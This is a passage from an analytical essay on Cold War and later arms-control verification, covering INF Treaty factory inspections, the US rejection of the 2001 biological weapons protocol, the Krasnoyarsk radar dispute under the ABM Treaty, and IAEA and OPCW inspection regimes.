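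Coe and Vaynman attribute the reversal mainly to a new assessment of the risk, after several Soviet agencies re-examined their old fears and found them exaggerated. Political leaders had also come to think that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, and inspections were likely to give Gorbachev more control over the arms industry. The treaty would also remove the Pershing IIs, which threatened the leadership directly. The evidence comes largely from memoirs by people who supported the change, so it may understate the military's case.

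Some Soviet offers were probably bluffs, as Coe and Vaynman concede. Once Soviet officials saw how nervous American agencies were, they could offer access that Washington was likely to decline, a tactic Washington had used on them for decades. But the Soviet planning before Reykjavik took place in private, which suggests that the Soviet leadership was serious about factory inspections.

### The American retreat

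By 1987 the American proposal included "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. Time reported that some hard-liners had seen the demand as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies later began to resist it because they feared Moscow would accept. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a missile plant owned by the American company Martin Marietta "drove our people up the wall". Officials worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, none of which the treaty would limit. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection, according to an October 1987 newspaper article cited by Coe and Vaynman.

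In August Shevardnadze proposed very strict inspection of missile sites, factories and chemical-weapons installations. At the end of the month the American negotiators eased their own demands to challenge inspections at only a few facilities, along with detailed data exchanges and periodic visits to missile sites.

The White House gave a different reason for the change. Under the terms reached at Reykjavik, each side would have kept 100 missiles outside Europe. In the summer of 1987 Gorbachev agreed to abolish these missiles everywhere. The White House said that this left no operating factories or launch sites to inspect, so it no longer needed the tougher checks. This is reasonable, since under a total ban a single missile is proof of a violation and nobody has to count the rest. Conservatives were not persuaded, and James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new terms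 did not guarantee Soviet compliance.

The ban made a narrower system easier to defend, but the FBI and the CIA had objected to the wider one because they worried about Soviet visitors in the United States, a concern that would have been the same with 100 missiles or none. The clearest evidence is the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, in which the agency's deputy director explained the finished treaty. He told the senators that only inspections anytime and anywhere, with no right of refusal, could offer any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviet Union had hidden no missile, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in the interests of the United States.

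Even the narrower terms were still in dispute less than a month before the signing. In November 1987, senior officials from both sides met to settle the last disagreements over verification, including one over American sites that Washington wanted to keep closed to Soviet inspectors. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoirs that becoming more certain about the other side put more of one's own secrets at risk.

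### What the inspectors could do

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. As the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains, it came with a memorandum setting out a shared database of the missiles and with protocols on destroying them and on inspection. The system worked in five steps:

1. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and related sites, and the other's inspectors visited the listed places to check the figures.
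2. Inspectors watched the other side destroy the missiles.
3. As each site closed, inspectors visited it to confirm that nothing was left.
4. For thirteen years, each side could visit former sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first and ten at the end.
5. Each side could keep up to thirty inspectors outside one factory belonging to the other. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets watched one at Magna, Utah.

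The treaty did not let inspectors demand to see unlisted sites, although both governments had offered such visits when they did not expect to have to allow them. Even so, Carnegie Endowment (2007) quotes a description of the system's "unparalleled intrusiveness".

Votkinsk was a special problem because the plant had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a slightly larger long-range missile that the treaty permitted. Both missiles travelled in closed canisters on trucks, so the Americans had to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving the plant disguised as an SS-25, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains. Opening every canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have given American officers a close look at the newest missile in the Soviet strategic force. The Americans would not have wanted to grant the same access at their own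 plants.

The first stages of the two missiles were alike, but the second stages had different dimensions. American engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who had started work on monitoring factory gates after the first talks collapsed, built a full-scale demonstration site. They developed an X-ray scanner that imaged a limited part of the canister as it left the plant. The image showed the size of the second stage, which identified the missile inside, but showed little else about its design. Inspectors could also look inside a few canisters each year.

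The scanner came close to the inspection the CIA had wanted in 1951, which would identify the type of weapon without showing how it worked. It depended on a convenient difference between two missiles. Soviet officials also had to trust an American-designed machine, and American experts had to explain the technology to them during the talks. Years later Soviet officials were still complaining that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

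### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The INF Treaty let American officials negotiate with one rival over which sites to open. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons, by contrast has many members and no inspectors. In 1995 some member states began negotiating a protocol to help check compliance. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, had prepared a 218-page compromise text. Under it, states would declare the laboratories and plants most relevant to the ban. A new international organisation would visit some of these sites at random, clear up doubtful declarations and investigate suspected violations.

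On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States would not support the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. The Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains his full speech.

Mahley's main technical argument was that the system would not find violations. A limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients for chemical weapons, so inspectors can visit all of them regularly. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do some weapons work, and Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. The organisation would visit a random sample of sites from a nearly random list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible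 and concluded that even these would not produce useful or complete information.

He also argued that the visits would do harm. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and full disclosure would help an enemy defeat its defences. Visits could also expose trade secrets, because a plant's capacity could reveal the size of the company's market and its equipment layout could reveal how the company cut costs. A company could refuse to show inspectors something, but the refusal might look suspicious, and a hostile government or competitor could use it to make a false accusation.

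These two arguments can both be true. A weapons programme could use ordinary equipment and leave few signs of its purpose, while a competitor who saw the same equipment at a legitimate company might learn how that company worked.

Mahley's remaining objections were political. Some delegations wanted to abolish the Australia Group once the protocol was in force. The group's member countries coordinate export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. He also warned that the new organisation might compete with existing international bodies and that the Senate was unlikely to approve the text.

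Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the speech point by point. They argued that Mahley had compared the protocol with a perfect system instead of with the convention alone, which had no mandatory declarations, visits or investigations of suspicious plants. No arms control inspection provides complete information, but inspections elsewhere had often resolved suspicions or strengthened them. They also disputed his numbers. The protocol required declarations only from the most relevant sites, and surveys had found 30 to 50 of these in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 across the five Nordic countries. The United States had successfully argued for a shorter list of biodefence and production sites, and then rejected the protocol partly because the list was incomplete.

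That last point is the critics' strongest, but their estimates come mostly from smaller countries with smaller biodefence programmes, so they do not show how many American sites would have been on the list. They also do not fully resolve the objection that a government could do weapons work in a laboratory it did not have to declare.

American experts also disagreed. Two weeks before the rejection, Mahley described his doubts to a House subcommittee in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the original convention talks, told the same hearing that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security.

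More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had spoken in favour of Toth's text. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, some diplomats suspected that a few delegations had endorsed it quickly to score "cheap points" before the expected American refusal. Because the United States refused first, those governments never had to show that they would accept the inspections themselves.

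The United States was secretive about its biodefence work before the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme which found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, chiefly to protect that work. This gave up a chance to inspect Russian laboratories, even though the United States knew by then that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret programme in violation of the convention. Throughout the 1990s it remained unsure whether Russia had ended the programme.

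### Which objections concerned a third party?

The table sorts the American objections by whether they would apply to any foreign inspector or only to an international body.

| Objection | When officials raised it | Whom it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors would learn weapon designs or manufacturing methods | 1951, 1964, 1987 | Any inspector |
| Visitors could enter sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty | 1984, 1987 | Any inspector, with more possible complainants under a treaty with many members |
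| Visitors would learn biodefence and commercial secrets | 2001 | Any inspector |
| Visits would not find violations | 2001 | Any inspector, since even the most intrusive visits would fail |
| Most visits would go to countries unlikely to cheat | 2001 | An international body that spreads its visits among members |
| Other states or competitors would make false accusations | 2001 | Mainly an international body |
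| The organisation would weaken export controls or compete with other bodies | 2001 | An international body |

The oldest and most frequent objections were about what any foreign visitor might see at American sites. They carried the most weight in 1987, during the INF Treaty negotiations. No government seriously proposed an international inspectorate for that treaty, so it is unclear from this episode whether American officials would have trusted a neutral inspector more than a Soviet one.

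The United States objected to an international body in particular because it would have less control over what it gave up and what it got in return. Under the INF Treaty, it accepted Soviet inspectors in Utah in return for American inspectors at Votkinsk. It could negotiate exclusions with a single government that also had secrets to protect, and each side could expect the other to abuse its visits if it did so first. Under the biological protocol, an organisation that the United States did not direct would have visited American laboratories, with no assurance of more visits to the countries the United States suspected.

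## What did the superpowers gain and lose by judging compliance themselves?

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that let no foreign inspectors into either country. The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement, part of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Each government monitored the other from outside and judged the other's compliance itself. Either could take complaints to a private joint commission, which had no power to rule on them. This worked fairly well for a decade of small disputes but badly after 1983, when the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar in a forbidden place. The two governments took six years to settle the matter.

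### The terms of 1972

The ABM Treaty let each side defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty banned nationwide defences, which might have stopped the other side's retaliatory missiles. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each party would check compliance with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The interim agreement repeated these terms almost word for word.

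The treaty did not define national technical means or mention satellites, and the United States did not publicly admit until 1978 that it took photographs from space. Even so, the treaty gave legal protection to satellite reconnaissance, which Moscow had called espionage ten years before it was signed.

The protection covered only monitoring that respected "generally recognized principles of international law", which would not have included sending a spy plane across the border. Neither side had to change the way it already built or repaired its weapons, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could go on doing so. This worried the Americans, so six days before the signing their delegation put on record the importance it attached to applying the ban on concealment to submarines being fitted out or berthed.

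### Counting silos instead of missiles

The freeze that President Johnson proposed in January 1964 would instead have limited "strategic nuclear vehicles", meaning the missiles and bombers themselves. A missile can go from a factory to a warehouse without any satellite photographing it, so a freeze on missiles would have required inspectors. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* shows that in June 1964 senior American officials were still undecided about how to control launchers, how far to restrict research and prototypes, and whether inspectors making spot checks would also need aerial surveillance.

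The Soviet Union rejected the freeze. In a secret Senate hearing in 1979, Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on the American preparations for SALT and later sat on the joint commission, described how the Americans then avoided the need for inspectors. The government declassified the hearing a few weeks later as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

Graybeal said that in about 1966 the Americans began planning to limit launchers instead of missiles. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that a missile is fired from, and a silo is fixed in place. American satellites had improved, and Graybeal said that better monitoring had made the SALT agreements possible.

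Under the interim agreement, neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Neither could enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, because a bigger silo could hold a bigger missile.

The Interim Agreement let each government build as many spare missiles as it liked and put several warheads on each missile, and satellites couldn't count the warheads through a closed silo door. The Americans had also wanted to ban mobile launchers on land, which are much harder to count than silos. They dropped the demand on 20 May 1972 to get an agreement, and announced unilaterally that they would regard such launchers as inconsistent with its objectives. The text, in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, also left out bombers,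 which satellites could see on airfields, so the difficulty of monitoring doesn't explain every gap.

Doing without inspectors had a drawback even before anyone alleged a violation. Both sides spent the 1970s adding warheads to the launchers they were allowed, and they had no agreed way to check how many each missile carried until START introduced inspectors.

### A commission without a judge

The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed questions about compliance. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted, and they met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no neutral member, and its rules contained no procedure for deciding who was right. Each side chose what information to provide. The commission also could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

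The Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal told the senators that this rule did not bind the American government, which had made clear in the negotiations that it could release the results if it thought doing so was in the national interest.

By 1979 the United States had raised eight complaints. In 1973 it found silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields, which would have broken the freeze if they were built to hold missiles. The Soviets said the silos were protected control rooms for launching missiles from other silos. After discussion and further intelligence, the Americans accepted this and closed the matter in 1977.

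In another case, American observers saw a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking long-range missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air defences against such missiles. Soviet officials denied any such test, and the tracking stopped soon afterwards. Nobody had to admit anything, but the Americans never found out for certain what the radar had been doing.

Soviet officials also complained. American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet to keep out the weather, and the officials said these hid the silos from Soviet satellites. The Americans denied trying to hide anything but made the shelters almost half as large in 1977. When the Soviets were still dissatisfied, the Americans stopped using the shelters in 1979. Graybeal called this the only legitimate complaint the Soviet side had made.

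The commission could not fill a gap in the agreement. In 1972 the two delegations failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the Americans issued their own definition and the Soviets rejected it. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was too big by the American definition but broke no agreed rule. An independent inspectorate could have measured the SS-19 but would have had no agreed size to compare it with. The two governments eventually agreed on a definition in the SALT II negotiations.

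The State Department said that in every case it raised, the Soviet activity stopped or new information removed the concern. Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, who had both run the American side of the commission, gave similarly favourable accounts. They were speaking while the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. But both sides did change their behaviour in some cases, and the United States gave way to a complaint about the shelters that it thought unfounded.

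### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

A nationwide missile defence needs large radars inside the country to direct its interceptors. These radars take years to build, while a government might make interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border, facing out, can detect an attack but is badly placed to guide a defence of the interior. Each side could use satellites to check the position and direction of the other's radars, and the years of construction would give warning of a violation.

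In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) publicised the find that August and attacked the Reagan administration for staying silent. The site was several hundred miles inside the border, and the antenna faced north-east across Soviet territory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, American analysts concluded that work had begun several years earlier.

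The satellites had found the radar late, but inspectors might not have found it any sooner, because teams checking declared missile defences would have had no reason to visit a clearing in the Siberian forest. If the treaty had made each side declare all its large radars to an inspectorate, Moscow might have reported this one earlier, though probably with the same explanation it gave when the Americans asked.

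Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two sides had agreed in 1972 to exempt space-tracking radars from one of the treaty's limits, so the dispute shifted from the radar's location to its purpose. American officials raised the issue in the commission (Gertz, 1985, *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*). In 1984 the administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the qualification.

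Senior American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. The Defense Department stressed that it could become part of a national missile defence. The CIA thought it could give early warning of an attack and might also pass data to a missile defence, according to the New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). British officials studied the American intelligence and thought the radar was unlikely to be meant for directing a defence. *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* reported that they found the Soviet explanation "plausible".

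An impartial inspectorate would have been most useful at this point. Its engineers could have recorded which way the antenna faced, worked out what it could detect, and told allied governments how well it suited space tracking. They could not have proved how the Soviet military would use it, because nobody had yet switched it on. The legal case also did not depend entirely on neutral evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Violation*, Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, and other prominent supporters of arms control also called the radar a violation.

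Soviet officials already knew the Americans were right. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of the direction of its antenna. The National Security Archive has published the note. Soviet officials would have learned nothing new from a neutral report, but they would have found their denials harder to maintain in public.

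### Charges and countercharges

By the time the radar appeared, the quiet procedure of the 1970s was already breaking down. An April 1983 newspaper story in Papers Past reported that the Reagan administration was reluctant to take its complaints to the commission and had leaked some of them instead. The Krasnoyarsk radar was also useful in American politics, because supporters of the administration's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, could cite it as proof that Moscow was breaking the treaty that restricted them.

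The Soviet side replied that the United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, with large new ones of a more powerful type, both outside American territory. American officials said that radars had stood at both sites in 1972 and that the treaty allowed modernisation. Soviet officials answered that none of the old radars had been of the new type. An inspectorate with authority to judge Krasnoyarsk would presumably have received this complaint too, and Washington could not be sure of winning.

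In September 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress tour the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar. The visitors confirmed what the satellites had shown and thought poorly of the workmanship. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a paper written for the Soviet leadership that November and now in the National Security Archive, treated the radar as something to bargain with. It proposed mothballing Krasnoyarsk if the Americans did the same with their radars at Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

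In July 1988 American officials debated whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend all or part of a treaty. The staff paper attached to Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* lists the arguments on each side. Some advisers thought a declaration was the only honest course, and twenty senators had written to President Reagan to demand one. Others pointed out that no department wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that making the accusation without acting on it would look weak. They also feared that Congress might pass a law in response to keep the United States within the treaty, which would restrict the missile-defence programme.

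Few of these arguments were about the evidence. An independent finding would have settled whether the radar broke the treaty, but Reagan would still have had to decide what to do about it. He would also have lost control of the timing, since an inspectorate might have announced a breach when he preferred to wait, or declined to announce one when he wanted to act.

Later that month the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar in return for an agreement to keep the treaty, but still denied any violation. It said it had stopped construction the previous October. The two sides made no progress at their five-yearly review of the treaty in August. Afterwards the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

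### An offer of outside scientists

In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into an international centre for space research. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze told Shultz a few days later that scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States, India, Japan and other countries would take over the site, and that the Soviet Union would remove any parts of the radar they found to break the treaty. Moscow was offering to let a group that included neutral experts do something close to judging whether a Soviet military installation complied with the treaty.

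Shultz objected, on good technical grounds, that the radar itself was the problem, whoever operated it, because the Soviet Union could easily convert it back to military use. The treaty was meant to give years of warning, and a finished radar would have removed most of that warning even if foreign scientists worked there. He was willing to consider a research centre on the site if the radar was gone.

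Shevardnadze also asked to send Soviet experts to Thule, and said that Moscow would drop its complaint if they found no violation. Shultz replied that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He meant that the dispute was about the law, since both sides knew a new radar was going up and disagreed only about whether the treaty allowed it. A neutral judge could have answered that question, but Shultz did not suggest one.

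The Soviet Union made the offer partly to save an expensive building and embarrass the Americans. Shevardnadze warned that Washington would have trouble explaining a refusal to the public. Still, the offer came closer to third-party judgement than anything the Soviet Union had proposed for its own strategic weapons since the test-ban talks, but the United States insisted on keeping the matter between the two governments.

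### The admission of 1989

In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning and that the builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a website on nuclear policy. On 23 October he told the Soviet legislature that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to tear down the radar and did so over the next few years.

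Shevardnadze suggested that the leadership had only gradually understood the mistake, although Katayev's note shows that officials knew by the end of 1986. Shevardnadze said he wanted to save the ABM Treaty and clear the way for a treaty on strategic weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported him as adding that Moscow now had the right to insist on an answer about Greenland and England.

An international ruling might have brought this about sooner by making it less humiliating. A foreign ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the Americans were determined to make the Russians "lose face" and the Russians were just as determined to avoid it. Soviet leaders might have found it easier to accept a finding by neutral engineers than to confess to Washington. But the strongest pressure on Moscow was the American refusal to conclude the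 strategic arms treaty Gorbachev wanted. An inspectorate could not have applied that pressure, and although it could have certified the demolition, that was also visible by satellite.

### Why each government kept the judgement

An accusation of cheating can wreck a treaty, so each government wanted to decide when to make one. In the United States, intelligence agencies reported their findings, officials from several departments reviewed them, and the president decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow. He could wait for better evidence or let a minor matter go. In 1976, for example, the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old missile launchers and admitted this before the Americans complained. Washington accepted a promise to finish by 1 June and to hold back new submarines until then.

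Secrecy about intelligence was another reason. To convince an international body, the United States would have had to show its evidence to officials from many countries, probably including Soviet ones. In the two-sided commission, each side chose how much to reveal. Graybeal thought that Soviet uncertainty about what American intelligence could detect was one of the best deterrents to cheating, and he warned against letting Soviet officials use even the commission to find out. But he knew of no complaint that the United States had dropped to protect its sources, and he noted that it could always publish its photographs, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis.

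Private talks also made it easier to back down. The Soviet Union could turn off a radar and the United States could remove its shelters without either admitting a violation. This worked only when both governments wanted to settle. Privacy did little to resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute once it was public and each side had an interest in winning it.

Each government also wanted to be able to leave a treaty. Under the ABM Treaty, either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He did not need to show that Russia had cheated, and no outside body reviewed his reasons. The wish to be able to withdraw is the weakest argument against an inspectorate,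 because the test-ban negotiators had agreed on a similar right in a treaty that included an international organisation. An inspectorate's report that the other side was complying fully would have made withdrawal more awkward but could not have prevented it.

### When one side stops cooperating

New START had far better monitoring than the 1972 agreements, including regular data exchanges and notices when missiles moved, but it depended on both governments taking part.

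In August 2022 Russia refused to resume New START inspections after the pandemic, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. That November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and a commission meeting. On 21 February, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits.

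New START contained no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Neither side had anywhere to take the dispute, because Russia had stopped attending the only commission set up to discuss it. Over the following months, the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, so Russia also lost much of what it had been learning about American forces.

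The United States could still count Russian silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, which inspectors had checked by looking under the cover at its tip. American officials therefore could no longer confirm that Russia was within the treaty's warhead limit, and they still could not when the treaty expired in February 2026.

An international inspectorate would not have kept Russian bases open against Moscow's wishes. The American-led command in South Korea had similarly expelled neutral inspectors in 1956. But Russia would have found it harder to cite American travel rules as a reason for shutting out inspectors from other countries, and those inspectors could have kept visiting American bases and reporting what they found. They would also have kept records that belonged to neither government. Washington probably would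 not have let them continue while Russian bases were closed to them, given how quickly it stopped sharing its own data.

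## Where did they accept international inspectors, and why there?

Washington and Moscow kept third parties away from their missiles, but in the same decades they helped set up international inspectorates for other purposes. They wrote the treaty that requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspectors. In 1991 they voted, along with China, to send United Nations inspectors into Iraq. In 1996 they signed a test-ban treaty with an international monitoring network, and they later let OPCW inspectors watch them destroy their own chemical weapons.

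| Inspectorate | Who collects the evidence | Who judges compliance | Who acts on a violation | What the nuclear powers kept out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The agency's inspectors | Its Board of Governors | The UN Security Council | Their weapons and military sites; they choose which civil plants to offer |
| OPCW | Its inspectors | An Executive Council of 41 members | All the members in conference, who can turn to the UN | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons; American law also lets the president refuse any inspection |
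| Test-ban organisation | Stations run by the host states, and inspectors if 30 of 51 council members agree | Each state for itself; the council reviews inspection reports | All the members in conference, who can turn to the UN | Secrets unrelated to testing |
| UN Special Commission in Iraq | Inspectors on loan from governments | The commission, reporting to the Security Council | The Security Council | Everything, since the teams worked only in Iraq |

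### Reactors in other countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a country keep nuclear weapons if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists five such countries: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. Each of these states reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then take measurements, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing.

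An inspectorate that tracks nuclear material can mostly stay out of military bases. As Coe and Vaynman point out, reactors and the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium are large, few and slow to produce material. Turning the material into a warhead is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many bases and pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. They see the same division in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspecting those bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack.

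The superpowers largely agreed that other countries should be inspected. In August 1967 their delegations in Geneva presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, leaving only the article on inspection blank. They had not settled who would inspect Western Europe, where West Germany and its neighbours had a joint nuclear authority, Euratom, with its own inspectors. Moscow did not trust these NATO allies to check one another and wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect West German plants, although it had called international inspectors spies when they were to visit Soviet ones.

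Industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspection would burden their companies and expose commercial secrets, while American companies escaped it. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered in response to open American civil plants to the IAEA as well. The treaty did not require this, and the resulting agreement, known as the Voluntary Offer, took effect only in 1980. According to the *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008), published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the agreement covers all civil plants except those of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which plants are eligible.

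The offer was a gesture of fairness to other countries and did little to check the United States. The treaty does not limit how many bombs the five nuclear powers may have, so even a perfect account of the uranium in an American power station could not show that the United States had too many.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites. The agency's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and inspectors may visit more places. According to an official American commentary, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States, the protocol's strongest supporter, to accept it too. The United States agreed, again with an exclusion for national security.

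The American version of the Additional Protocol covers uranium mines and other places that hold no nuclear material. But it lets Washington decide when to use managed access, in which the host hides sensitive equipment or documents during a visit. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that all five nuclear powers' protocols differ significantly from the model. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress called American acceptance "completely voluntary". In January 2004, an official told senators that approving the protocol would help Washington persuade every other country to adopt one (Acronym Institute, 2004).

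China long denounced the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992. It has since behaved much like the other four. Its voluntary offer, in force since 1989, covers civil plants that it selects. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring an additional protocol into force, but the protocol mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

### Chemical weapons

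The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, came closer to international inspection of the superpowers' own arsenals. It bans a whole class of weapons that both held in large quantities. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch.

The two governments had already worked out between themselves how to declare chemical weapons and verify their destruction. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017), a Soviet–American memorandum of 1989 and a destruction agreement of 1990 partly shaped the OPCW's procedures for both. By the time international inspectors arrived, each side had a good idea of what the inspectors would need to see.

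Russia destroyed its 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons at seven plants, finishing at Kizner in September 2017 (OPCW, 2017). The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes from all countries (OPCW, 2023). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023).

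The superpowers accepted international inspectors at the plants where they destroyed their chemical weapons. Zorin had objected in 1961 that inspectors would count the weapons a state kept, but these inspectors counted weapons that were about to be destroyed, and the state would keep none. The Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* calls the American stockpile "obsolete". Neither government relied on these weapons to deter a nuclear attack, so an enemy who learned where the depots were would have gained little.

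Inspectors also make routine visits to declared former weapons sites and to civil chemical factories. According to DJILP, a law journal at the University of Denver, the organisation carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries in its first seventeen years.

Challenge inspections are much more intrusive. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's director-general picks the team and must give the accused state at least twelve hours' notice before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, agree within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

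No single government can block such a visit. The Soviet Union would not accept that condition in the test-ban talks, and the United States would not accept it for missiles in 1987. The accused state may still shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and it may propose ways of proving its innocence other than full access. The inspectors report the facts and how much the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state has broken the convention and whether the accuser has abused its right to request an inspection.

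Routine inspections have a long record, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years, so nobody knows how one would work at a secret American, Russian or Chinese base.

### The American law of 1998

The law Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. Article IX of the convention requires each member to permit challenge inspections and has no such exception. A president who used this power would probably break the convention while complying with U.S. law.

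Among its smaller safeguards, the law requires every inspection to have permission from the American office that deals with the OPCW. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge, which requires evidence that someone has probably broken the law. The convention allows a few hours for preparation, so a reluctant owner could seriously delay an inspection.

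Other provisions in the U.S. Code guard against inspections revealing unrelated information. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons, and courts cannot review the president's objection to an individual inspector. Inspectors may not examine a company's prices, research or patents unless the convention requires it. They may not send samples to a laboratory abroad, even though other governments might be more likely to believe a foreign laboratory. Congress also barred federal environmental and workplace-safety officials from going along, apparently so that a company would not be fined for unrelated violations after admitting chemical weapons inspectors.

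Together these rules give the United States considerable control over an inspectorate it does not run. They also set a poor example, since any other government could pass a similar law and refuse American requests.

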